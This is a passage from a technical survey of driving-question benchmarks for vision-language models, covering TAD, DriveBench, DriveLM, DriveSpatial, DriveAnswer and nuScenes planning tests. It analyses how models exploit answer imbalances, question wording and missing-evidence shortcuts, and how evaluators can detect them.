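The TAD team's first method, Scene-CoT, has the model describe four frames from each segment in steps: the scene, the ego vehicle's motion, other vehicles' motion, and a summary. A separate language model then answers the question from these descriptions, without any images. Scene-CoT raised the 7B Qwen model's average from 44.5% to 48.7% but lowered InternVL3-38B's from 56.5% to 54.0%. It also increased the time per question from two seconds to 47 with InternVL3-8B.

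TCogMap worked much better, with gains of up to 17.7 points. It applies fixed rules to the ego vehicle's recorded position and heading, which nuScenes provides, to classify the vehicle's motion in each segment. A heading change of more than 10 degrees, for instance, counts as a turn. The model then receives the frames along with a line of text for each segment, such as one saying that the ego vehicle is stopped. Giving the 7B Qwen model the raw positions as text instead didn't help, so the improvement came from describing the motion in words.

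However, TCogMap's eight possible descriptions are the same as the eight answers. When asked to name the ego vehicle's action, three models of different sizes, from two families, all scored exactly 80.53% with TCogMap. Most likely they copied the description, and the rules are right about 80.5% of the time. In a test with InternVL3-8B, the descriptions alone beat the video frames alone on five of the seven tasks.

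TCogMap is sensible engineering, since every car can measure its own motion. But most of its gain doesn't come from a better understanding of video. The smaller gain on questions about other vehicles (from 43.2% to 47.8% for InternVL3-8B) is more interesting because the description doesn't contain the answer. This gain fits the closing-gap example, in which the model needed the ego vehicle's motion to tell whether the other car was moving.

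### Forwards or backwards

In October 2026, Sreeram and colleagues, from MIT and the University of Haifa, asked models simpler questions: whether a car was driving forwards or backwards, going left or right, and accelerating or decelerating. They made 200 videos of each of the six motions in the simulator CARLA, showing the car from outside with a stationary vehicle nearby for reference. They also filmed 60 real videos from inside a car, half of them at night. The table shows how often each model answered correctly on the simulated videos.

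| Correct answers in % | Forwards | Backwards | Accelerating | Decelerating | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 100 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 18.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 100 | 0 | 27.5 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100 | 0 | 99.5 | 3.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100 | 0 | 99 | 13 | 23 | 97 |
| InternVL3.5 | 100 | 0 | 98.5 | 10.5 | 39 | 95 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 8.5 | 90.5 |

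Every model answered "forwards" every time, so accuracy averaged over both directions was 50%, the same as expected from random guessing. The models also did this with the real videos. Some did better on other questions about those videos, such as Qwen3-VL with 85% on left or right, but that is only 17 correct answers out of 20.

Sreeram and colleagues then tried to help the models. Drawing a green box around the stationary vehicle made little difference in most cases. Showing one labelled example of each motion raised Qwen3-VL's score on acceleration from 56% to 77%, but its score on telling forwards from backwards motion stayed at about 50%. Adding instructions to reason step by step, which explained for instance that a stationary object looks larger as the car approaches it, brought the acceleration score back down to 69%.

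Fine-tuning worked far better. After training on 320 videos for each pair of motions, the models scored between 96% and 100% on 80 new ones in all but one case. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also did well. For Qwen2.5-VL, a classifier given the same image features as the language model distinguished forwards from backwards in 97.5% of cases. The language model always answered "forwards", even though it evidently had the information it needed.

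For Qwen3-VL, the classifier scored 55% before the step that merges neighbouring image features and 97.5% after it. Merging can't add information about the video, so the motion information must have been in the features already, in a form that the small classifier failed to learn. Sreeram and colleagues instead describe such cases as a strengthening of the motion information.

They ran no tests with single frames or shuffled frames, and they acknowledge this gap. The trained models and classifiers might have used something visible in each frame rather than motion. If the simulator rendered brake lights, for example, one frame would be enough to tell deceleration from acceleration. They also conclude that current models often behave like frame-by-frame recognisers with strong biases. The table clearly supports the claim about biases, but the claim about frame-by-frame recognition needs the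 missing tests.

### Checking that a question needs video

A model may score well on a video benchmark without using the video, by guessing from the wording of the question or recognising a clue in one frame. Sreeram and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such shortcuts explain a surprisingly large share of scores on common video benchmarks. An evaluator can check for them by asking the same questions with some or all of the video removed.

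| Input | What the model can still use |
|---|---|
| Question only | Wording and common answers |
| One frame | The above, and anything visible at that moment |
| One frame, repeated | The same, with the usual number of images |
| All frames, shuffled | Everything visible in the clip, but not its order |
| All frames, in order | Everything |

In the closing-gap example, a single frame shows a car 35 pixels tall. Shuffled frames might show it at 47, 70 and 35 pixels, so a model can tell that the distance is changing but needs the correct order to tell whether the car is getting closer. A model designed for video may do badly with a single image simply because the input is unfamiliar, which is why the repeated frame is useful.

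In an invented example, a model scores 70% with the full video, 66% with one frame and 45% with the question alone. Only four percentage points depend on having the full video, and the 70% score mostly measures recognition.

TAD reports a question-only test of InternVL3-8B. The model's scores were often close to chance, which shows that the questions need images, but not that they need more than one. A model could list the frames in which a truck is visible by judging each frame separately. Many of the other vehicles in TAD are stationary, and a car parked at the kerb often looks parked in a single frame. But questions about which action came first should be impossible to answer reliably from one frame, and a single-frame test could confirm this.

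Equal scores with and without video can mean that the question doesn't need video or that the model doesn't use it. For example, a model that always answers "forwards" gets 50% with every kind of input. Testing people separates the two explanations. If their scores drop without the video and the model's don't, the model is ignoring the motion.

Playing a clip backwards is another useful test for questions about direction. The images stay the same, but the correct answer changes from "forwards" to "backwards", so a model that gives the same answer to both versions can't be using the order of the images. This works best on empty roads, since any other traffic would also appear to drive in reverse.

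### Several cameras over several moments

*STSBench* (Fruhwirth-Reisinger, Malić and colleagues, 2025) combines video with several camera views. Its 971 multiple-choice questions on nuScenes cover 43 kinds of event, including interactions between two other road users, such as a car waiting for a pedestrian to cross. Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues found these events by searching the labels automatically, then had people check the results. For common events, they chose a sample that varied in position, distance and occlusion, so that the easiest cases wouldn't dominate.

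*STSBench* uses only keyframes, and according to *From Segments to Scenes* its clips last no more than three seconds. A pedestrian can step off the kerb in that time, but a car approaching from behind at a relative speed of 10 km/h gains only about 8 metres, so slow overtaking doesn't fit in a clip. InternVL3-8B averaged 43.0% on the benchmark, and 39.5% on interactions between two other road users.

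*DriveSpatial* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) draws on five datasets, including nuScenes and one recorded from trucks. It links each object's labels across cameras and moments to generate 15,670 questions, about 17% of them on temporal reasoning. On a subset of 1,000 questions, people scored 89.0% on the temporal tasks and GPT-5 scored 57.7%. The gap was largest on memory, where people scored 91.0% and GPT-5 scored 48.8% when asked about an object that had disappeared. The subset has only 50 questions per task, so the scores for single tasks are rough.

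Vo and colleagues built a useful rule into their question generator. If a question is about the relative positions of two objects across views, no single camera may show both. A similar rule for time would exclude any question that can be answered from a single moment. They tested their rule by removing cameras, and Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the temporal tasks fell from 47.7% with all cameras to 39.6% with two and 29.7% with none. Removing moments in the same way would show how much those tasks depend on time.

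They also gave models a top-down map drawn from the dataset's labels, which raised Qwen3-VL's temporal score to 54.5%. Step-by-step reasoning without the map lowered the baseline score slightly, to 46.2%. Similarly, in TAD, a description of the ego vehicle's motion helped models more than step-by-step reasoning did.

### Dashcam incidents

*AUTOPILOT VQA* (Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues, 2026) collects over 600 dashcam clips. About 27% show collisions and 11% show near misses. The questions cover who was involved, where the impact occurred and what might have prevented it. Unlike Drive-P2D, the benchmark includes "unknown" and "not applicable" as answers, so a model can get credit for recognising that a clip doesn't show enough to answer the question.

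In a public competition with 59 teams, the best score was 65.8%, while many entries scored 39% or 40%. Damodharan and colleagues think models probably struggled most with cause and effect, but they don't give scores by question. Every question has equal weight, including those on the weather, the time of day and the road surface, which one frame can usually answer. Some of these are also easy to guess; the road, for example, is dry in 83% of the clips. The best score could therefore come from good temporal reasoning, or mostly from recognising the surroundings.

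Explaining a collision is also different from anticipating one. A model that receives the whole clip may see damaged cars in the last frame and work backwards, but a driver has to act before the collision. Li and colleagues include questions about the future in VLADBench, such as whether a vehicle will cut in or a pedestrian will cross. A benchmark builder could do the same with collision clips by stopping each one a second or two before impact and using the remaining frames to determine the correct answer.

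## Correct answers given without enough evidence

Removing the side views, lidar or earlier frames doesn't always lower a model's score. In the lane-change example above, a model given only the front image could still correctly answer "no", by guessing or by defaulting to the cautious answer, and get full credit.

Models can guess well for several reasons, and an evaluator can check for each of them.

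| What the model relies on | Example | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Common answers | Most recorded cars are going straight on | Calculate the score of the most common answer |
| Wording | The question names a camera and a position in its image | Ask the question without images |
| Driving habits | "Slow down" is rarely marked wrong | Include scenes in which slowing down is a mistake |
| Memory | The test images and their labels were in the training data | Use new recordings |

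Guessing makes models look more capable than they are. It can also hide failures, because a model that guesses from habit fails in unusual situations, and the test may include too few of these to lower its score much.

### Always answering "going straight"

DriveLM-nuScenes is a set of driving questions that people wrote about nuScenes scenes. Some are multiple-choice questions about what the ego vehicle will do next, and *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* reports that "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of them. A program that always gave this answer would score about 78.6% without using any images, but it would get every turn wrong.

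Such an imbalance also makes real progress hard to detect. If a model works out a share s of the answers from the images and guesses the rest, and a share g of its guesses are right, its score is

A = s + (1 − s) · g

With g at 78.6%, a model that works out 30% of the answers scores 85.0%, and one that works out 40% scores 87.2%. A ten-point increase in the share of answers worked out therefore adds only about two points to the score.

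Accuracy can even rank models wrongly. A model that gets 75% of the straight cases and 75% of the turns right scores 75%, less than the program that never predicts a turn. Balanced accuracy avoids this by computing accuracy separately for each correct answer and averaging the results. If the possible answers are straight, left and right, the model still scores 75%, but the program scores only 33%.

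### Planning without cameras

Researchers found a similar problem in the nuScenes planning test. The test's main score is the average distance between the proposed path and the human driver's. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small network that used no camera or lidar data. Its only input was 21 numbers representing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right.

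AD-MLP's planned path was 0.29 metres from the driver's on average, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. AD-MLP collided slightly more often (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of only two or three cases out of 4,819. The command also revealed part of the future path that the planner had to predict, because Zhai and colleagues followed common practice and set it to "left" if the car would move more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds.

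In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions because they came from a human driver and might reveal the answer. Their version, Ego-MLP, did about as well as the best camera-based planners. They also tested how blanking VAD's images or changing its speed reading affected it.

| Planner | Average distance from the driver's path | Paths that hit a road user or object | Paths that hit a kerb |
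|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with the speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

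When the images were blanked, VAD scored zero on detecting objects and mapping the road, but its path moved only 9 centimetres further from the driver's. Halving the speed reading moved the path by almost three metres. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, since the car is driving straight in 73.9% of it.

The cameras did make a difference, but mostly in rare cases. Without them, VAD's paths hit road users or objects about 60% more often and kerbs 50% more often. An evaluator who looked only at the average distance would hardly have noticed that the planner had no camera input.

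The survey *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the NAVSIM benchmark replaced nuScenes as the standard open-loop planning test from 2025. In NAVSIM, a program plans once from recorded data. A simulator then follows the plan for a few seconds and scores collisions, progress, comfort and whether the car stays on the road. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classifies the first version as open-loop, because the plan doesn't affect what the program receives next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced NAVSIM v2, which adds a second stage with synthetic images that depend on the first plan.

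Researchers also use closed-loop tests. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes one, HUGSIM, which has 436 scenarios from nuScenes and three other datasets, so nuScenes recordings are still useful for testing planners. A planner without cameras fails quickly in a closed loop. One such planner, AD-MLP, had a success rate of 1% in the benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025).

*MomADv2* (2026) still reports nuScenes path errors, along with results from NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. It also includes predictions up to six seconds ahead, where assuming that the car will keep moving as before is less accurate than over shorter periods.

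### DriveBench: the same questions without images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* introduced DriveBench in 2025 to test whether VLMs use the images when they answer driving questions. The benchmark covers only 200 moments from nuScenes, each recorded by six cameras. Every image has a clean version and 15 corrupted ones (with fog, motion blur or a failed camera, for example), which brings the total to 19,200 frames. A 17th setting gives the model only text. Of the 20,498 questions, only 1,261 are about the clean images.

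The team chose the 200 moments so that the answers would be better balanced than in DriveLM. They also removed questions that depended heavily on earlier frames and favored questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly from a single moment. So images should help with most of the remaining questions.

For the text-only setting, the team replaced the images with black ones. The table shows the accuracy of seven models on two sets of 200 multiple-choice questions. One set is about how an object is moving, and the other is about what the ego vehicle will do next.

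| Correct answers in % | Object, with images | Object, without | Ego vehicle, with images | Ego vehicle, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | about 33 | about 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Humans | 93.3 | not tested | 69.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
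| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

On questions about the ego vehicle's behaviour, most models scored close to chance even with the images. Their scores could barely fall without them, so an unchanged score there doesn't mean that the models could answer correctly without relying on the images.

On the questions about objects, four models scored between 50% and 60% without any images, well above chance. One reason is that each question includes the name of a camera and the object's coordinates in its image. A car in the middle of the rear camera's image is probably following the ego vehicle and going straight ahead. Another reason is that some answers are common. The team found that LLaVA-1.5 consistently answered "going ahead" however the images were corrupted. If it also did so without images, that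 answer must be correct for about half of these questions despite the balancing, and GPT-4o's 59% is only nine points better than giving that answer every time.

Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B scored below chance, and may have done so by favouring wrong options or by declining to answer. The published accuracies don't separate refusals from wrong guesses, so a score below chance may not be worse than one at chance. In another test, the team mentioned the corruption in the question, and accuracy usually fell. Some models sensibly responded that they couldn't determine the object's motion accurately from the image, which lowered their scores.

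The team had GPT-3.5 grade the open-ended answers. On planning questions, GPT-4o scored 75.75 out of 100 with the images and 73.21 without them. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any street, and a grader without the images can't easily tell whether the model based it on the street shown. But without the images, Qwen2-VL 72B's score on questions about what other road users would do fell from 49.35 to 5.57.

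On the ego vehicle's behaviour, corrupting the images lowered the human score from 69.5 to 54.1, but GPT-4o's only from 45.4 to 44.3. (These scores are also GPT-3.5's grades, so they differ from the accuracies in the table.) GPT-4o's smaller drop is more likely to be because it mostly wasn't using the images, while the people were, than because it is more robust. Someone who tested only the corrupted images might still conclude that VLMs are more robust than people.

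High accuracy on corrupted images can also come from labels. In *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) describe a system that came fourth in a public contest on driving questions. They gave the model the nuScenes annotations as text, including the class, state and distance of nearby objects. They also told it that no other objects existed, and banned words such as "maybe" and "likely". They report 96% accuracy under severe corruption, although overall accuracy was 67.37%. A car on the road has no annotators to supply such a list, and if annotators missed a pedestrian, the model would be told that no pedestrian was there.

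### Test images in the training data

Developers may have trained their models on the same nuScenes images later used to test them. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* warns of this but doesn't measure the effect.

DriveBench took its 200 moments from DriveLM's training data. One of the models it tested, also called DriveLM, had learned from DriveLM-nuScenes, so it had most likely trained on the same images and many of the same answers. It still scored only 16.85 on perception, compared with 35.37 for GPT-4o, but it came first by a wide margin on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. DriveBench concludes that training on this data mostly improved the form of the answers.

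The Qwen team states in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* that it used only the training portions of the public driving datasets. This should keep the test images out, but the model is still trained on the same cameras, streets and styles of question.

That familiarity can be enough for a high score. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) reports that models trained on driving questions easily memorise patterns in them, sometimes without using the images. Even after training on a deliberately harder set, the model scored over 96% on new questions of the same kind.

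None of these works tests whether a general model has memorized particular nuScenes scenes. A test could show the model a front image and ask what the rear camera recorded at the same moment. A model that did much better on nuScenes than on recordings made after its training would probably have memorized the scenes. This would be a serious problem for front-camera benchmarks, because the model could correctly answer questions about the road behind without receiving that view.

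### Giving credit for declining to answer

Ordinary scoring does not penalize guessing. Drive-P2D has no "cannot tell" option. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* includes one, "None", but models rarely chose it when they should have. On the six or so questions whose answers no camera supported, Claude and Qwen2.5-VL each chose it once, and the other four models never did.

Deducting points for wrong answers does little to discourage guessing when one answer is usually correct, unless the deduction is large. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). "Going straight" is correct 78.6% of the time, so guessing it raises the expected score unless a wrong answer loses more than 3.7 points.

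DriveAnswer, a benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, has 20,151 questions about 802 nuScenes scenes. Each question comes with two sets of unaltered images. The first contains enough evidence for the answer and the second doesn't, so the correct response to the second is to abstain. Often the object in question is still visible in the second set. For example, the question may be whether a car is moving, with several frames of the car in the first set and only one in the second.

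The paired score over N questions is

Pair = (1/N) · Σ [correct with enough evidence] · [abstains without it]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and so does one that always abstains. A stricter version also requires the model to draw boxes around all the objects that the answer depends on. Each box must have an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true one, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

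Nguyen and colleagues took the answers from the nuScenes labels and maps. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the tested models, worded the questions without access to the answers. A reviewer checked 120 questions and agreed that the first set was sufficient in 117 cases and that the second was insufficient in 117. In nine cases, it was unclear which object the question referred to.

The main test has 2,830 questions from 38 scenes. The table shows the results for models with no special training.

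| Score in % | Correct with enough evidence | Abstains without it | Both (paired score) | Both, and locates the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31 | 69.47 | 44.35 | 21.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81 | 49.26 | 17.42 | 7.49 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44 | 44.06 | 13.71 | 0.04 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64 | 41.02 | 14.13 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47 | 29.33 | 8.62 | 0.00 |

The last three models hardly ever drew an acceptable box, perhaps because they gave coordinates in a different format. Nguyen and colleagues also asked for the boxes separately from the answers, so a correct box doesn't prove that the model used that object when it answered.

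Motion questions had the largest gap. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.23% of them correctly with several frames, but its paired score was only 1.08%, or 12 of 1,109 questions. It almost never abstained when it had only one frame. If most of the objects were stationary, a model could also achieve high accuracy by always answering "stationary".

The standard is strict, though. A single frame of a car parked in a row at the kerb is good evidence that it isn't moving, and many drivers would say so. None of DriveAnswer's metrics measures how often the unsupported answers were right. If they were nearly always right, some of the answers counted as failures would be reasonable inferences.

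### What training taught the models

Nguyen and colleagues then trained Gemma and Qwen to answer when the evidence was sufficient and abstain when it wasn't. Gemma's paired score rose from 44.35% to 81.20%, and Qwen's from 17.42% to 82.86%. Adding training in drawing boxes raised Gemma's strictest score to 62.37%, but barely changed its paired score.

These gains could mean that the models learned to judge whether evidence is sufficient, or that they learned to recognize a reduced input. For motion questions, the insufficient version keeps only the images from one moment. Each image comes with a text label giving its camera and time, so a model could learn to abstain whenever all the labels show the same time. The table shows Gemma's paired scores before and after training.

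| Question type | Test questions | What the insufficient version lacks | Before, in % | After, in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position relative to another object | 868 | A view that establishes it | 51.27 | 92.63 |
| Position on the map, such as on a walkway | 185 | A view that establishes it | 51.89 | 50.27 |
| Moving or stationary | 1,109 | Other moments | 33.90 | 84.76 |
| How a relation changes over time | 438 | Other moments | 46.35 | 52.74 |
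| Whether another moment identifies an object | 29 | Other moments | 93.10 | 100 |
| Whether another camera identifies an object | 201 | The other camera | 53.73 | 100 |

Motion questions account for over half of the overall gain. On these questions, Gemma's accuracy when it had enough evidence rose by only 8 points, while its abstention rate on single frames rose from 44.72% to 100%.

The perfect scores in the last two rows are suspicious. Before training, every model's correct answers and unnecessary abstentions on these questions added up to 100%, so no model ever chose a wrong answer other than abstaining, apparently because the only alternative was "yes, it can be identified". A model could then get full marks by answering "yes" when shown several images and abstaining when shown one. After the first round of training, Qwen had a paired score of 100% on the questions about another camera,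 but met the strictest standard on only 1% of them. It answered that a second view identified the car, but usually couldn't locate the car in both views.

In one of several checks for shortcuts, Nguyen and colleagues removed the images but kept the text and the labels. Untrained Gemma then abstained on 96.42% of the questions it should have been able to answer with the images, and its paired score fell to 3.08%. So an untrained model does poorly on these questions without the images. But they ran this check only before training, and a model would learn the shortcut during training.

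Another check used a rule that is given the true answer and abstains only if one of the objects is out of sight. It got 37.21% of the pairs right. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that visibility alone isn't enough to judge sufficiency. But the two position types make up exactly 37.21% of the test, so the rule seems to get all of those pairs right and all the others wrong. In the others, the insufficient version lacks moments or cameras. Abstaining whenever an object is missing or there is only one image might therefore be enough to abstain correctly in almost every pair.

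The same problem affects a separate set of 161 driving decisions, where the model chooses to proceed, slow or stop. Always answering "slow" gets 77.02% right, but its balanced accuracy is 33.33%. A model that answered "slow" for a sequence of frames and abstained for a single moment would also have a paired score of 77.02%. The trained versions of Gemma and Qwen scored between 63% and 76%.

The results on relative position are better evidence of learning. There Gemma abstained correctly in 98.96% of cases and unnecessarily in only 5.88%, so it had probably learned to check whether the object was visible. Knowing that one frame can't show motion is also useful, even if a model applies that knowledge mechanically. But a mechanical rule would fail if the model received five frames and a lorry hid the car in four of them.

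An evaluator could test for this directly by giving the trained models such sequences, or by repeating a single frame to fill the usual input length. Running the models without images would also help. If they still abstained on the reduced inputs and answered the full ones, they would be relying on the labels.

The results may not apply to other models or places. The five models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters where their names give a size, and there are no scores for the largest commercial models. With only 38 test scenes, the 95% interval for Gemma's best paired score runs from 78.7% to 85.9%. The training and test scenes are different, but all come from the nuScenes cars, so a high score doesn't show that a model would abstain when it should with other cameras.
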